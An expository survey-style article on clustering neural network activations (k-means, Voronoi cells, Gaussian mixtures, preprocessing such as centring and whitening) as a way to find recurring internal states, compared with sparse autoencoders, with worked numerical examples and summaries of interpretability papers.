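# Clustering neural network activations to find recurring internal states, compared with sparse dictionary methods

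## Activations, internal states and two ways of describing them

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. Clustering methods group similar lists together. If a group keeps turning up on inputs that share something recognisable, such as talk about films or the word "in", a researcher can interpret it as a state that the network returns to. Sparse dictionary methods instead describe each list as a sum of a few reusable parts. Both belong to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes, and both are unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies in advance what to look for. Sparse dictionaries are now the standard choice, but clustering, the older idea, has reappeared in several recent papers.

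### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position of its input. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next one. If we record one vector per token after each layer, a ten-token sentence yields 200 activations in a 20-layer model.

Most of the studies discussed here take those vectors from the residual stream, the shared running vector through which the layers of a transformer pass information to one another. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector with which the model first represents the token) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream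 and adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the vector to mean anything on its own. Clustering uses the distances and angles between activations, which stay the same under rotation.

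To collect activations, a researcher runs text through a trained model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the vector at a chosen layer for every token. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, fed in 128 passages of 128 tokens at a time, so each full batch gave 16,384 activations. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text, to fit each of their models of the activation space. The researcher also records which passage produced each vector, because the usual way to find out what a group of vectors means is to read the passages behind it and look for what they share.

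The same word gives a different activation in each context, because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens. Clustering activations can therefore find more than a list of the vocabulary.

### The region picture and the sum picture

If activations with similar meanings lie close together, it is natural to describe an activation by its location. A clustering method assigns activations to K clusters. Each cluster covers a region of activation space, and its centroid is the mean of its members. An internal state is a cluster viewed as a condition that the network enters repeatedly, across inputs or over time. In this region picture, a single label, such as "state 412 of 1,000", can be the whole description of an activation.

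In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature as a property of the input that has its own direction in activation space. In this sum picture, when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

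Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, such as more than 512 features in a 512-dimensional space. "Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates this with a tiny network that has to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five are usually present, the trained network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is rarely present, the network represents extra features by letting their directions overlap. Because these directions are not quite perpendicular, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, an effect called interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference stays low, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of what remains. The experiment shows that superposition arises in small artificial networks. Many researchers think it also arises in large language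 models, but this is still a hypothesis.

If ten properties can each be present or absent independently of the rest, ten directions are enough to describe every combination. Giving each combination its own region takes 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, regions, and a list of those regions doesn't record which ones differ in only one property. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) make a general argument of this kind in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The volume of activation space grows exponentially with its dimension, and they see no way to search or enumerate it without first breaking it into independent parts.

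One reply is that a model's activations occupy very little of that volume. Shafran and colleagues build on earlier evidence that activations cluster by meaning, with only a few degrees of freedom within each cluster. They also criticize the sum picture because it scatters a concept that needs several dimensions, or that follows a curve, over many separate directions, and somebody must then decide which of them belong together. Their method combines the two pictures by describing an activation as a region plus an offset within that region.

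Rumbelow acknowledges that a pure region method can show that an activation lies near both region A and region B, but cannot split it into an A part and a B part. Rumbelow argues that this split is often unnecessary for detecting a concept or tracking how activations change when a model receives further training. That seems right, but which description works better depends partly on the question and partly on the shape of real activations, which has to be measured.

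### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, a few of which can be scaled and added together to approximate each activation. Researchers usually learn one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that computes a coefficient for every direction, then adds up the scaled directions to rebuild the activation it received. Training favours accurate rebuilding and penalises the total size of the coefficients, so most of them end up at zero. A direction together with its coefficient is called a dictionary feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied this method mainly to residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions, then interpreted each feature from the text on which it was active. A dictionary can have many more features than the activations have dimensions.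 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer in a small transformer. They took no position on whether a network is really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Elman's nouns and verbs

The region picture long predates transformers. Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a sequence. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, receiving its own previous activation along with each new input. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", built from 29 nouns and verbs. The network received each word as 31 bits with a single bit switched on, so nothing in the input made "woman" more like "girl" than like "smash".

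The next word in such a stream could not be predicted exactly, so Elman compared the network's output with how often each word actually followed. The two matched well, with a mean cosine of 0.916 (1 would mean identical proportions). He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the 150 hidden-layer activations at every word. He averaged these activations over all occurrences of each of the 29 words. Hierarchical clustering arranged the averages in a tree, with similar words on neighbouring branches.

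The verbs formed one large branch and the nouns formed another. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates. The animates split further into humans and animals, and the inanimates included separate branches for foods and breakable objects. The network had not been given any of these categories. Elman described the result geometrically, with nouns in one region of the space, verbs in another, and broader categories occupying larger regions.

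Elman credits Tony Plate with spotting a problem with the averaging. A hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words. Nouns of one kind tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual activations. The tree was too big to print, but he reports that its upper structure matched the first one and that no occurrence of any word appeared on another word's branch. This addresses the concern about averages. Running the same clustering on the network before training would have made the case more convincing, but Elman reports no such test.

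The same problem affects the paper's experiment with an invented word. Elman replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with "zog", a word absent from the network's training, and allowed no further learning. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been, which shows how much of an activation comes from context. But the tree again has one entry per word. The entry for "zog" is an average over the contexts of "man", so it should resemble the entry for "man" for the reason Plate gave.

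Elman also looked inside the clusters for single words. Occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence grouped together, apart from those at the end, and occurrences of "girl" were arranged the same way. He concluded that the occurrences of one word have the same spatial relation to each other as the occurrences of another. This implies that a change of context shifts different words in a similar direction, so the founding example of the region picture also contains part of the sum picture.

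Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) had already done a similar clustering in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained an Elman network on strings from an artificial grammar, then clustered its hidden activations.

### Activation atlases

Almost three decades later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of this sort for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They ran one million images through it and kept the activation vector at one random patch of each image. They then used an algorithm called UMAP to place the vectors on a plane, with similar ones near each other. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce that average. The map has an area of animal heads, another of printed text, and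 a region where ground gradually changes to beach and then to open water.

The researchers tested predictions drawn from the maps. One cell seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. As predicted, pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, the classification changed to the intended class about 40% of the time. The researchers had picked promising pairs of classes, and they say that many comparisons reveal nothing similar.

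A grid cell is only loosely a cluster, because UMAP distorts distances when it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means and two other clustering methods, but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. They call that judgement subjective, and it concerns pictures of centroids from an image network, so it is weak evidence about clusters of text. They also acknowledge a limitation that matters more here, which is that an atlas completely loses the combinatorial structure of activations, which are built from many parts that can mix in new ways. An atlas shows only activations the network has already produced, so it doesn't help readers think about new combinations.

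### Clustering neurons, weights or directions instead

The saved activations form a table with one row per token and one column per dimension. Clustering activations groups the rows, so each cluster is a set of tokens for which the network had similar activations. Clustering neurons groups the columns to find units that tend to be active together. This makes little sense in the residual stream, because a rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged would mix the columns. Clustering weights is different from both, because weights are fixed after training and don't change with the input.

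Clustering activations is most easily confused with arranging the directions of a trained sparse dictionary. Bricken and colleagues did the latter when they used UMAP to place 4,608 dictionary features on a plane. A clump on such a map is a family of related features rather than a state of the network, and a single activation may involve features from several clumps.

### Variance explained and L0

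Comparisons of these methods often report variance explained, which measures how much of the activations a description preserves. It equals 1 minus a ratio: the total squared distance between the activations and their reconstructions, divided by the total squared distance between the activations and their overall mean. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and replacing every activation with the mean scores 0. Measuring from the mean is important because, as Rumbelow notes, residual-stream activations share a large common offset from zero. If the measure used zero instead, a method could score well by reproducing only that offset.

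L0 is the number of dictionary features active for one activation, usually given as an average over many.

For example, the four two-dimensional activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have a mean of (0, 0). Each lies at a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from the mean, for a total of 40. Grouping them into two clusters, one on the right and one on the left, gives centroids (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each activation is 1 away from its centroid, so the total squared error is 4 and the variance explained is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. A dictionary with four directions (right, left, up and down) reconstructs (3, 1) exactly as three units of right plus one unit of up, with an L0 of 2.

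| Description of the four activations | Total squared error | Variance explained | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 40 | 0 | does not apply |
| Two centroids | 4 | 0.9 | does not apply |
| Dictionary, one feature allowed | 4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Dictionary, two features allowed | 0 | 1.0 | 2 |

Four clusters with one activation in each would also reduce the error to zero, but they would summarise nothing. A dictionary can also reduce its error by letting more features be active at once, so a figure for variance explained means little without K or L0 beside it. Even then, it measures how accurately the activations are reconstructed, not whether the clusters or features make sense to a person. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether their autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

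## How k-means groups activations, and its assumption of round clusters

K-means is the simplest clustering method in wide use. The researcher chooses a number K, and k-means searches for K centroids such that each activation is as close as possible to its nearest one. Some newer methods build on k-means. For example, Shafran and colleagues run it first to place the centres of their regions.

### The objective and Lloyd's algorithm

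Suppose there are n activations, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, and let c(i) be the centroid of the cluster that contains activation i. K-means tries to minimise the total squared error

E = ‖x<sub>1</sub> − c(1)‖² + ‖x<sub>2</sub> − c(2)‖² + … + ‖x<sub>n</sub> − c(n)‖²

Here ‖x − c‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all dimensions. E uses the same squared error as variance explained, so for a fixed K the grouping with the lowest E also has the highest variance explained.

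Trying every grouping is hopeless, since there are more than 500,000 ways to divide even 20 activations into two clusters. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from a guess at the centroids (often K of the activations themselves) and then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations now assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the error E. In the first, an activation changes cluster only if another centroid is closer, so its contribution to E falls. In the second, for a cluster of m activations with mean x̄, the total squared distance to any point c equals the total squared distance to x̄ plus m‖x̄ − c‖². Moving the centroid from c to x̄ therefore lowers E by m‖x̄ − c‖². Because E never rises and the number of possible groupings is finite, the algorithm eventually stops, though sometimes at a poor grouping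 that a different start would have avoided.

Suppose k-means is run with K = 2 on five activations in two dimensions: A (0, 0), B (0, 2), C (2, 1), D (8, 0) and E (8, 2). The centroids start at A and C, which is a bad guess because both are on the left. B has a squared distance of 4 from A and 5 from C, so it joins A's cluster. D and E are nearer to C, so they join C's. The total squared error is 78. The centroids then move to the means of their clusters, (0, 1) and (6, 1), which reduces the error to 28 and completes the first iteration. C is now closer to the first centroid than to its own, so it switches clusters in the next iteration.

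| Step | Centroids | Clusters | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | (0, 0) and (2, 1) | A, B and C, D, E | 78 |
| First update | (0, 1) and (6, 1) | A, B and C, D, E | 28 |
| Second assignment | (0, 1) and (6, 1) | A, B, C and D, E | 16 |
| Second update | (0.67, 1) and (8, 1) | A, B, C and D, E | 6.67 |

A third assignment changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

### Voronoi cells

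The final centroids divide the whole space into cells, including the parts that contain no data. Each cell contains the points closer to its centroid than to any other, and the set of cells is called a Voronoi partition. The boundary between two neighbouring cells consists of points equally far from both centroids. It is flat and crosses the line between the centroids at its midpoint and at a right angle. In the example, the boundary is the vertical line at 4.33. The researcher labels a new activation by finding the nearest centroid.

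K-means assigns every possible vector to a cluster, even a vector unlike any the network has produced. A cluster label therefore doesn't indicate whether an activation is typical of its cluster.

Rumbelow's one-pass method, exemplar partitioning, also produces a Voronoi partition, but each cell surrounds a stored activation (an exemplar) instead of a mean. Rumbelow avoided updating means as activations streamed in because this often produced huge regions that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the activations. Lloyd's algorithm should be less prone to this because it recomputes every assignment after each update.

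### Why k-means prefers round clusters

Euclidean distance gives every direction equal weight. A difference of 3 units costs the same in a direction where activations vary by 1 unit as in one where they vary by 100. The points at a given cost from a centroid form a sphere, and the sphere has the same size for every cluster. (K-means is also the limiting case of a Gaussian mixture whose components are all equally round and shrink towards zero width.)

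The total squared distance of the activations from their overall mean is the same however they are grouped. It equals the error E plus the sum, over all activations, of the squared distance from the overall mean to the activation's centroid. Lowering E therefore means spreading the centroids out, so k-means tends to split clusters along directions in which the data are most spread out, whether or not there is a gap there.

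Suppose two groups of equal size are centred at (0, 0) and (0, 4). Both follow a bell curve in each dimension, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. On a plot, they look like two long horizontal streaks with a clear gap between them, because their centres are eight vertical standard deviations apart.

If k-means separates the streaks correctly, the mean squared distance from a point to its cluster center is the variance within a streak, which is 10² + 0.5² = 100.25. Suppose it instead cuts both streaks down the middle, into a left half and a right half. Cutting a bell curve in half leaves each half with 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the original variance, so the horizontal part of the mean squared distance falls from 100 to 36.3. The vertical part rises from 0.25 to 4.25, because each cluster now mixes points from both streaks, which lie 2 units above and below the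 common mean. The total is about 40.6. K-means minimizes this total, so it favors the wrong split, which explains 61% of the variance, compared with 4% for the right split. The streaks would have to be about 16 units apart, or 32 vertical standard deviations, before the right split had the lower total.

A larger K can help k-means separate the two streaks. With 8 clusters, the mean squared distance from a point to its cluster center is about 7.7 if both streaks are cut into eight vertical slices, and 12.0 if each streak gets four clusters of its own. K-means minimizes this distance, so it mixes the streaks. With 16 clusters, giving each streak eight of its own produces the lower value, 3.7 against 5.2. K-means then keeps the streaks apart, but it splits each one into eight clusters, and someone has to recognize that those clusters belong together.

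Unequal group sizes cause a similar problem. Suppose two groups have the same bell-shaped spread in one direction and lie some distance apart in another. If they are equally large, k-means does better by separating them once that distance exceeds about 1.6 standard deviations of the spread. If one group contains only 1% of the activations, the distance has to be about 8 standard deviations, because separating the groups moves so few points much closer to their cluster's center. K-means can therefore merge a rare internal state with a common one even when there is a clear gap between them.

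K-means also puts the wall halfway between two centroids regardless of how wide the groups are. If a broad group with a standard deviation of 4 is centred at 0 and a narrow one with a standard deviation of 0.5 is centred at 10, the wall at 5 assigns about 11% of the broad group to the narrow one. Recomputing the centroids moves the wall further into the broad group, so it misassigns even more of that group. Language models seem to have both broad and narrow regions. Shafran and colleagues found some that cover a whole theme, such as films of several genres, and others that contain little more than a single token, such as "National".

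### What real activations look like

K-means would be a natural choice if activations formed compact balls of similar size. Several measurements suggest that they don't.

Researchers usually detect the common offset of activations with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In thousands of dimensions, random directions would have cosines close to 0. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, paired up programs at random and found average cosines between 0.84 and 0.95 across the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They also divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the individual vectors, which gave ratios of 0.92 to 0.97. The two results agree, because for vectors of equal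 length the average cosine is the square of this ratio. If the lengths are treated as equal, about 85% to 94% of a vector's squared length comes from the offset. Their vectors are averages over all the tokens of a program, and averaging probably makes programs look more alike than single tokens would. For unrelated questions, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

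The offset on its own has no effect on ordinary k-means, because subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged. Unequal variance is a bigger problem. If a few directions vary far more than the rest, they largely determine which centroid is nearest to each activation.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed how few dimensions this can involve. They studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 dimensions, and measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity of random token pairs. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99.6% of the average similarity. One dimension in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

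A dimension with a large but constant value would only add to the offset, so they also checked which dimensions made some pairs more similar than others. After they deleted one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, and the most similar pairs were largely different from before. Euclidean distance gave similar results. When they set the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero inside the network, the predictions hardly changed, so the distances in these two models mostly reflected dimensions that had little effect on the output.

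Individual coordinates often stand out like this in practice, although the rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues gives no reason to expect it. More recent models differ greatly in how much they do. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Very few of these components held 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but not in Gemma 2, Llama or OLMo 2. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports very large values at every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 that increase with model size.

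In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) ran text in ten languages through 21 models. For each model, they counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages appeared to mix most. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Principal components for 98% of variance |
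|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but OPT-6.7B's variance is spread over thousands of directions, while almost all of Qwen3-8B's lies in two. A high cosine is therefore not a reliable sign that k-means will work poorly. The number of principal components needed to explain most of the variance is a better guide. In Qwen3-8B, the directions outside the top two hold only 2% of the variance, so a clustering that captured them perfectly but ignored the top two would have a variance explained of at most 0.02. This geometry does not seem to harm the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the best of the five model families at carrying over a task learned in English to other languages.

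### The first token

The activation at the start of a passage is often unlike the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between activations of first-position tokens was above 0.99, whatever the words were, compared with 0.623 between activations of tokens in other positions.

Current models behave similarly. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), LLaMA-3.2-1B received five random tokens without the special token that usually marks the start of a text. The first token still acquired enormous values in the network's second block, but the other four did not. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation suddenly grows at one layer, and the residual stream carries it through the later ones. Each layer of such a model rescales the vector it reads from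 the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that this rescaling makes the vectors for tokens with enormous values nearly identical. Their similarity therefore reflects their role in the network's computation more than their meaning.

First-token activations can make a k-means clustering look much more informative than it is. Suppose passages are 128 tokens long and the first-token activations all sit at one point, 30 times as far from the mean of the other activations as those activations typically are. Fewer than 1% of the activations are first tokens, but separating them from the rest gives a variance explained of 0.88 with only two clusters, even though the clustering has found only where passages begin. A few first tokens can also produce the kind of concentration in the table above, so they are worth checking before looking for a cause in the rest of the data. The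 simplest fix is to leave them out, unless the first token is what the researcher wants to study.

### Are individual clusters round?

A set of activations can be stretched overall and still consist of round clusters. Cai, Huang and colleagues argued for something close to this in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021). They agreed that most activations of models such as BERT lie in a narrow cone, but found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces inside it. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) summarises their result as local isotropy, where isotropy means that the data spread equally in all directions. If that held within every cluster, it would support using k-means.

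*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) tests this by running k-means, subtracting each cluster's mean from its members and then measuring isotropy. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 did not, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that their use of cosine similarity may explain the disagreement.

That explanation is plausible, because average cosine is a poor test of roundness. Once the mean is subtracted, any cluster that is symmetric about its centre has an average cosine of about 0, including the long streaks in the worked case. *IsoScore* (2021) argues more broadly that no existing measure really captured isotropy. Its own measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.18 for every transformer tested, though those scores describe whole clouds rather than single clusters. The low-dimensional surfaces that Cai and colleagues describe also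 count against round clusters, since a flat sheet in a 768-dimensional space is very far from round.

### Preprocessing, and what it discards

K-means uses distances as given, so the main remedy is to change them before clustering. The table shows how four treatments affect which of the two ways k-means splits the streaks. Values of the k-means objective are comparable only within a row.

| Treatment | Average cost of the right split | Average cost of the left-right split |
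|---|---|---|
| None, or centring alone | 100.25 | 40.6 |
| Centring, then scaling to unit length | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Standardising each dimension | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| PCA, keeping one principal component | 100 | 36.3 |

**Centring** subtracts the overall mean from every activation. It discards only the offset, and it matters mainly when cosine similarity is used. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1 but are still 2 units apart.

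Even with cosines, centring can change less than this example suggests. Holmström and colleagues tested one measure based on each activation's five nearest neighbours by cosine. On a scale from 0 to 1, centring moved its score by only 0.003 on average across the 21 models. The offset makes all cosines high but can leave their order almost unchanged, and that order determines which neighbours are nearest.

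**Scaling to unit length** divides each centred activation by its length, leaving only its direction. This stops a few very large activations from dominating the error. The squared Euclidean distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so k-means on these vectors groups them by angle. Spherical k-means also rescales each centroid to length 1 after every update.

Rumbelow's method also compares directions, on the grounds that most researchers already think of features as directions. Unusually, it computes the centre by averaging the directions of the uncentred activations and then choosing a suitable length for the result. This way, a first token with enormous values has no more influence on the centre's direction than any other token.

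Scaling centred activations to unit length discards their distance from the mean, which in the sum picture can show how strongly a feature is present. An activation close to the mean may also have a direction that is mostly noise, yet it counts as much as any other. The network may well use distance from the mean. Each layer rescales what it reads, but it rescales the uncentred vector, whose length is a different quantity. Scaling to unit length also doesn't correct unequal variance. In the worked case, most points lie much further across than up, so their directions still point mainly left or right.

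**Standardising** subtracts the mean and divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that no single coordinate can dominate. Of the treatments in the table, only this one leads k-means to the right answer. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several treatments by how well the resulting cosines matched human ratings of word similarity, and standardising did best. It improved the match everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary too much. The test used 4,577 word pairs and averaged each word's activations over hundreds of sentences, so it is better evidence about the meanings of words than about clusters of individual tokens.

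Standardising amplifies noise. Suppose two groups are centred at −10 and 10 in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1, and another 99 dimensions contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before standardising, the right split explains 98% of the variance. Afterwards it explains only 1%, because each noisy dimension now counts as much as the informative one. The right split is still the best, but by a much smaller margin. Standardising also makes the result depend on the coordinate axes, so rotating the residual stream could change the clusters even though it would leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

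**Whitening** removes that dependence by rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing by the standard deviation along each, so that the whole cloud varies equally in every direction. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy requires the absence of clusters. Read literally, this seems too strong, since the two streaks are still separate after whitening. But the conflict is serious for a few tight clusters in a large space. Fifty centroids can differ from one another in at most 49 directions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, at least 3,951 directions therefore contain only scatter within clusters, and whitening gives each of them the same weight as the directions that separate the clusters.

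PCA can also reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. The researcher keeps the principal components with the most variance and discards the rest, which makes clustering faster and removes some noise. This assumes that directions with little variance contain little of interest. In the worked case, the across direction holds 96% of the variance, so keeping only enough components to reach 95% would discard the only direction that separates the groups.

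Holmström and colleagues found the same failure in real models when they examined a published method for measuring whether a model represents its languages in a shared way. The method uses PCA to keep 98% of the variance, fits a Gaussian mixture labelled by language, and counts how often a token fits another language's part of the mixture better than its own. A high count is supposed to mean that the representation is shared. In BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3-3B, the method gave high counts at layers where just two principal components held 98% of the variance. Simple classifiers trained to recognise an activation's language did no better than guessing among the ten languages when given only the retained components, but were right 96% to 99% of the time when given only the discarded directions. The preprocessing had therefore removed the differences between languages before the clustering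 began. K-means would have had no better chance of finding them after the same preprocessing, and skipping PCA would not have helped much, because the two retained components dominate the raw distances.

The opposite approach is to delete the top few principal components and keep everything else. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The outcome depended heavily on how many they removed. Deleting components may also discard something the network uses. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links extreme dimensions in the last layer of many recent models to a tendency to predict frequent words.

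All of these treatments except scaling to unit length apply one fixed transformation to the whole space. Such a transformation can make every cluster round only if the clusters are all stretched in the same directions, but *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* reports that they can be stretched in different directions. If one cluster is wide and its neighbour is tall, rescaling the axes to make the first round stretches the second further.

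## Gaussian mixtures and mixtures of factor analysers

A Gaussian mixture treats the activations as random draws from K overlapping bell-shaped clouds, called components. Each component has its own shape, so different clusters can be stretched in different directions. Fitting the mixture means looking for the K components that make the recorded activations most probable.

### The density and the responsibilities

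Each component k has a mean μ<sub>k</sub>, a weight q<sub>k</sub> (the share of activations that come from it) and a covariance matrix C<sub>k</sub>, which holds its variance in every direction. The weights add up to 1. The density of the mixture at an activation x is

p(x) = q<sub>1</sub>N(x; μ<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>) + … + q<sub>K</sub>N(x; μ<sub>K</sub>, C<sub>K</sub>)

where N is the Gaussian density in d dimensions:

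N(x; μ, C) = exp(−D²/2) / √((2π)<sup>d</sup> det C), with D² = (x − μ)<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>(x − μ)

D is the distance from x to the mean, measured in the component's standard deviations. A difference of 3 units counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 0.03 where it is 100. The determinant det C is the product of the variances along the component's principal axes. Dividing by its square root lowers the density of wide components, which would otherwise be favoured over narrow ones everywhere.

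The responsibility of component k for x is the probability that x came from it:

r<sub>k</sub>(x) = q<sub>k</sub>N(x; μ<sub>k</sub>, C<sub>k</sub>) / p(x)

The responsibilities for one activation add up to 1. To get an ordinary cluster label, the researcher picks the component with the largest responsibility.

Gaussian mixtures do better on two of the cases where k-means failed. In one, with the broad group centred at 0 and the narrow group centred at 10, k-means assigned 11% of the broad group to the narrow one. With equal weights and the correct widths, a mixture assigns the narrow component only the interval from about 8.5 to 11.8, which contains 1.5% of the broad group. Beyond 11.8 the broad component has the larger responsibility again, so its region lies on both sides of the narrow one, which is impossible in a Voronoi partition with two centroids.

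The other case was the pair of long horizontal streaks, which k-means split into left and right halves. Two components shaped like the streaks give an average log density of −5.14 per activation, while a left-right split reaches −5.86 at best. Log densities add across activations, so for 1,000 activations this difference of 0.72 makes the data about e<sup>720</sup> times as probable under the streak-shaped components.

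### Expectation-maximisation

The usual fitting procedure is expectation-maximisation (EM), which resembles Lloyd's algorithm with fractional assignments. From a starting guess, it repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation.** Compute the responsibility of every component for every activation, using the current means, weights and covariances.
2. **Maximisation.** Let n<sub>k</sub> be the sum of component k's responsibilities over all n activations. Set its weight to n<sub>k</sub>/n, its mean to the average of the activations weighted by r<sub>k</sub>, and its covariance to the average of (x − μ<sub>k</sub>)(x − μ<sub>k</sub>)<sup>T</sup> with the same weighting.

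For example, suppose three activations lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10, and two components are centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 4 and a weight of one half. The first component has a responsibility of 0.96 for the activation at 0, 0.65 for the one at 4 and 0.04 for the one at 10. The maximisation step therefore moves its mean to 1.83 and the second component's mean to 8.14, and changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. K-means would assign the activation at 4 entirely to the first cluster, giving centroids of 2 and 10.

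*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that no iteration of EM can lower the likelihood, the probability density of the whole dataset under the mixture. EM therefore climbs to a local maximum, which may not be the best one, as with Lloyd's algorithm.

### K-means as a limiting case

A Gaussian mixture reduces to k-means when all its weights are equal, all its covariances are spherical with the same variance σ², and σ² shrinks towards zero.

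Under the first two restrictions, the determinants and weights cancel, and each responsibility is proportional to exp(−‖x − μ<sub>k</sub>‖²/2σ²). In the five-point example of Lloyd's algorithm, activation B had squared distances of 4 and 5 from the two starting centroids, so the ratio of its responsibilities is exp(1/2σ²). The nearer component's responsibility is 0.62 when σ² = 1, 0.993 when σ² = 0.1, and within about e<sup>−50</sup> of 1 when σ² = 0.01. As σ² approaches 0, each activation is assigned entirely to its nearest centre and the weighted average in the maximisation step becomes the mean of a cluster's members, as in the two steps of Lloyd's algorithm.

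The objectives converge as well. If we multiply the negative log-likelihood by 2σ², each activation contributes

−2σ² ln[exp(−‖x − μ<sub>1</sub>‖²/2σ²) + … + exp(−‖x − μ<sub>K</sub>‖²/2σ²)]

plus 2σ² ln K and dσ² ln(2πσ²), which both vanish as σ² goes to zero. Let m be the squared distance from x to its nearest centre. The sum in the brackets is at least exp(−m/2σ²) and at most K times that, so the contribution lies between m − 2σ² ln K and m. In the limit it equals m, and adding up m over all activations gives the k-means error E. Broderick, Kulis and Jordan (2012), in *MAD-Bayes*, describe this correspondence and apply the same limit to more elaborate models, including one that allows an activation to belong to several groups at once.

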